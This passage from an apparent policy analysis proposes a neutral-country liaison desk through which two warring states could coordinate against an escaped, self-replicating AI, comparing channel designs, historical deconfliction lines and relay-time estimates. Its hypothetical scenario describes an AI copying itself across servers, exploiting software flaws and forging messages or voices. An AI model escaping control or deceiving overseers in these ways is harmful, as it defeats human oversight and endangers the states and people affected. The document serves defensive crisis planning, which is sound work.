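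The presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The principle applies to armed forces and doesn't settle who answers the channel overnight, or how quickly. Trump and Xi may have another chance to settle this in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

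Whether the channel lasts could depend on who runs it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, and that China will follow up through them. Trade officials had the meetings and political backing to reach an agreement quickly. But if they keep running the channel, a tariff dispute could shut it down. An earlier AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how it was staffed. A White House director and an acting special envoy led the American side, and the envoy's post disappeared too.

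### Competing designs

Researchers have proposed several ways to fill in the missing details. Two come from Elmgren's institute, IAPS. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, proposed a third, a communication system called CATALINK that it designed for nuclear crises.

| Design | Who would use it | What it would carry | Likely weakness in a war |
|---|---|---|---|
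| IAPS incident channel | Foreign ministries, with technical agencies behind them | Factual notices about incidents, plus routine exchanges | Either side can stop answering |
| IAPS standing dialogue | Officials, company representatives and cyber specialists in subgroups | Definitions, notification rules and reviews of past incidents | Meetings are easy to cancel |
| IST's CATALINK | Leaders of several countries | Short, secure texts when other networks have failed | Little room for technical data |

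Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead the American side of the incident channel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers, would supply the expertise. China could pair its foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they expect political quarrels to disrupt military channels first. China's record supports this expectation, but the call between the Indian and Pakistani directors is a counterexample. Once two states are fighting, military officers may be the only people with a reason to talk every day.

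In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a broader forum that would agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information regularly, and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. That model is good for building habits but weak for emergencies, because the meetings can be suspended when relations worsen. China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024, about 20 months later.

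Analysts also disagree about how much to attempt at first. Paul Triolo thinks the dialogue could become a mechanism for managing crises, with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, consider that too ambitious and prefer regular contact between government specialists, perhaps with a promise to call when something urgent happens. Their caution makes sense for rivals with years to build trust, but A and B don't have that long, and a promise to call wouldn't tell B's duty officer what to do with the message.

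MacCarthy and Schonander also report that in Geneva the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes a related "expertise-authority gap" inside each country, where companies and universities know the most about advanced AI but only governments can manage a national crisis. Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. For A and B, each contact needs both an engineer who understands the message and the telephone number of the officer with permission to act on it.

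In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of IST argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. CATALINK, by contrast, is meant to let governments talk when ordinary networks have failed. IST's published design combines a simple device for short messages with a mesh of relays that can use several radio frequencies and doesn't depend on the internet. The hardware and software would be open to inspection, so that no government has to trust another's equipment.

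CATALINK suits an AI emergency surprisingly well. A has to assume that the AI could read or forge messages on any complicated computer connected to the internet, and either government may have cut its own links to contain the spread. An intruder has less to exploit in a small device with little software. A 64-character fingerprint would fit into a short text, although a list of several hundred addresses probably wouldn't. But CATALINK was meant for leaders, so the agencies that can disconnect servers would need a second set of devices.

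### Technical links between hostile states

National computer emergency teams already do much of what A and B would need. They collect reports of attacks, warn the owners of infected machines and ask foreign teams to deal with computers abroad. Some teams cooperate even though their governments are rivals. The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea have met every year since 2013, and teams from China and Taiwan have taken part in the same regional exercises. These teams deal mostly with criminals, whom all of them want to stop.

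War interferes with such cooperation. In March 2022 FIRST, the worldwide association of emergency teams, suspended its members from Russia and Belarus. Individual engineers could still write to people they knew, but the Russian teams lost their official access to shared mailing lists and meetings. A professional association's rules can therefore cut technical contact even if the specialists on both sides want to keep it.

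The United Nations runs a directory that includes states with no such ties. Since May 2024, governments have used it to name diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents, and more than 100 have joined. UN staff send all contacts a test message every six months. A reply shows that somebody reads messages sent to that address, but not that this person would answer an enemy on a Sunday or could get a server disconnected. A useful test for A and B would be unannounced, come at night as often as by day, and measure the time until an engineer opened the attached file. They should record the slowest answers as well as the median. If nine tests take ten minutes and the tenth takes two days, the median is still ten minutes, but the response in a real emergency might be as slow as the tenth.

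American and Russian officers began using a telephone line in 2015 to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. In June 2017, Russia announced that it was suspending the arrangement because the United States had shot down a Syrian jet. The top American general said the same day that the line was still in use. Officers on both sides evidently still wanted to avoid collisions despite Russia's announcement.

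But the line could only settle what the officer on the other end controlled. On 7 February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on American troops near Deir ez-Zor. The Americans called before and during the attack, and Russian officers told them the force wasn't theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers. An officer in B might also tell A that a group of servers has no connection with B's government, and be wrong or lying.

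The International Space Station is the best example of technical staff who kept working together. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NASA still had specialists at the Russian control centre near Moscow, and Russia still had its own in Houston. That July the two agencies agreed to exchange seats on each other's spacecraft. They had little choice, because the Russian part of the station supplied most of the thrust to keep it in orbit, while the American part supplied electricity and the gyroscopes that normally control its orientation. If either side had withdrawn, its own crew would have been in danger.

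Even so, the engineers had no influence over the rest of their governments. In November 2021 the Russian military destroyed an old satellite in a test, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to take shelter. Likewise, a good relationship between A's and B's specialists wouldn't stop B's air force from bombing a data centre during a cleanup.

None of these states were formally at war with each other, so their cases are only partial evidence for A and B. Russia and Ukraine are a closer match. Under the 2022 grain agreement, both sent staff to a coordination centre in Istanbul, where they worked alongside Turkish and UN officials. The centre opened on 27 July, and the first ship left Odesa five days later. Teams that included both Russians and Ukrainians inspected the ships.

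Russia stopped taking part in the centre on 29 October, after a drone attack on its fleet, and returned on 2 November. Turkey and the UN kept ships moving without it, and twelve left Ukrainian ports on 31 October. This suggests that a neutral host can keep a technical operation going for a few days when one side leaves in anger. But the arrangement ended when Russia withdrew for good the following July.

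### A desk on neutral ground

C could host a similar centre for A and B, on a much smaller scale. Xiao recommends third countries as places where Chinese and American researchers can speak frankly. Putting an emergency desk on neutral ground also means that neither enemy controls the building. North and South Korea opened a joint liaison office in 2018 at Kaesong, on the northern side of the border, and North Korea blew it up in June 2020. The building had been empty since January because of the pandemic, so nobody was hurt.

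A and B would each keep one engineer on duty at all times, in separate rooms with a shared room between them. C would provide another engineer, an interpreter and security. The liaisons should come from the agencies that can order a server disconnected, or at least be able to call those agencies directly. Sending only a diplomat would repeat the mismatch at Geneva.

**Permitted information.** Each government would give its liaisons a written list, so that nobody has to ask the capital about every sentence. A clear mandate also protects a liaison from later accusations of treason. The list could look like this:

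| Liaisons may share | Liaisons may not share |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the weights | The weights themselves |
| Addresses of replicas in the other country | How their own side found those replicas |
| Number of replicas and their start times | Which military units are affected |
| How to isolate a server without losing its records | Details of their own defences |
| A repair for the flaw the AI exploits | A working attack that uses the flaw |

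The last row is the hardest. If the AI has discovered a previously unknown flaw in common software, B needs to fix it, but describing the flaw would give B a weapon against A. A's engineers could send a patch first and explain the flaw later, although a good engineer in B may be able to work out the flaw from the patch within hours. If the AI is spreading fast, A probably has to accept that risk.

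Each delegation would bring its own encryption equipment and have at least two links to its capital, one of which doesn't rely on the internet. C shouldn't supply the equipment, because enemies at war will remember that the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. The liaisons would also need codes on paper to prove who they are, because an AI might imitate a voice or a face on a video call.

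To hand over a message, A's liaison would print it and copy the technical file to a disc. Both liaisons would open the file on an isolated computer in the shared room and check that it matches the printed fingerprint. C's engineer would record the time and keep a sealed copy. C would still not vouch for the contents, but neither side could later deny having received them.

The simplest way to protect the liaisons legally is to make them members of their countries' embassies in C. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations then protects them from arrest, and only C can expel them, so A's liaisons could stay even if B expelled A's diplomats from its own territory. The embassies would need C's consent to install a radio transmitter. Under the Hague rules of 1907, a state at war may not set up a station on neutral territory to communicate with its armed forces, so the liaisons should report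 to civilian agencies. B's generals, for example, would have to get updates from B's cyber agency.

### Spying, cost, idleness and expulsion

Each government would suspect the other of sending spies as liaisons, and would sometimes be right. But a liaison in C has no access to the enemy's networks and learns only what the other side chooses to reveal. A and B presumably already have intelligence officers in C, since neutral capitals tend to attract them. The greater risk is that a question reveals something about the side asking it. If B asks whether the AI can attack a certain version of a control system, A learns that B uses that version. B could hide the question among several others or ask for a general list, though either would take longer. Some leakage is unavoidable, and a government that can't accept any should use only one-way warnings.

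The cost depends mostly on night shifts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about five people. With one seat each for A, B and C, and one for an interpreter, the desk needs about 20 people. At an assumed $250,000 per person a year, that comes to $5 million a year. A cheaper version would keep C's staff on duty at night and let the two liaisons sleep within ten minutes of the building. It would cost about half as much and probably lose less than half an hour in an emergency.

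Idleness is a more serious problem, because good engineers won't want to spend two years waiting for an event that may never happen, and their agencies may send people they can spare. The American and Russian militaries opened a line in 2022 to prevent accidents around Ukraine, and by late November the Americans had used it for a real message only once. The desk should therefore handle ordinary work every day, such as notices about criminal hackers who attack hospitals in both countries. The liaisons could also run the unannounced tests and go home after six or twelve months. Rotation keeps their technical knowledge fresh but gives them less time to get to know each other. Overlapping the rotations by a month would help.

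B can't expel A's liaison from C, but after a battle it might recall its own liaison or tell them to stop answering. C should then be able to accept messages on B's behalf and send them through its embassy, as the Turkish and UN officials carried on without Russia. That would delay A by several hours, but A would still have its engineer in the room to answer C's questions. C could also come under pressure to close the desk, for instance if one side accused it of helping the other. A written agreement requiring 30 days' notice wouldn't prevent this, but it would give C an excuse to resist.

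### Relay times in the invented case

The estimates below assume that A and B have agreed on a procedure and delegated authority in advance. A and B have no direct line, so the one here is hypothetical. It ends at a ministry, as such lines often do, while the liaisons can telephone the responsible agency themselves. The times for both routes are guesses based on the steps involved.

| Step, middle case | Through C's embassies | Direct line | Desk in C |
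|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and clearance in A | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Sending and receipt | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Delivery or handover | 2 hours | None | 10 minutes |
| Translation and checking | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Passage to someone who can act | 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| **Relay time, one way** | **4 hours 15 minutes** | **1 hour 50 minutes** | **1 hour 30 minutes** |
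| **Hour zero to the first step in B** | **84 hours** | **82 hours** | **82 hours** |

In the low case, both links take about 30 minutes instead of 40. In the high case, with C's embassy in B closed, the relay through C takes 52 hours. If B doesn't answer the direct line, A has to use that route anyway, so it should send the message both ways from the start. With the desk, the high case might take 24 hours if B's liaison is present but has trouble reaching B. That would cut the total, counted from hour zero, from 520 hours to 492. If B has recalled its liaison, the relay takes 52 hours again.

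Saving two or three hours in the middle case makes a modest difference. At the Toronto worm's average pace, there would be about 5% fewer replicas when B takes its first step. If the replicas doubled every six hours, there would be about a quarter fewer, unless the AI had already run out of machines.

The desk saves more time after the first message. Suppose B has five technical questions and needs each answer before it can ask the next. Through C's embassies, each exchange takes about eight and a half hours plus the engineers' time, so all five take more than 42 hours. At the desk, A's liaison might answer some at once and get each of the others answered from home within an hour, so all five would take at most about five hours. If B couldn't start a general cleanup without the answers, and the replicas spread at the Toronto worm's pace, there would be half as many replicas if the cleanup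 started 37 hours sooner.

The liaisons might also shorten the 72 hours that people in A spend noticing the escape and identifying the AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed four days to discover that they were investigating the same incident, and two engineers comparing unexplained traces every morning could have realized this sooner. But A and B would have to let the liaisons discuss unconfirmed suspicions, which a government at war may be least willing to share.
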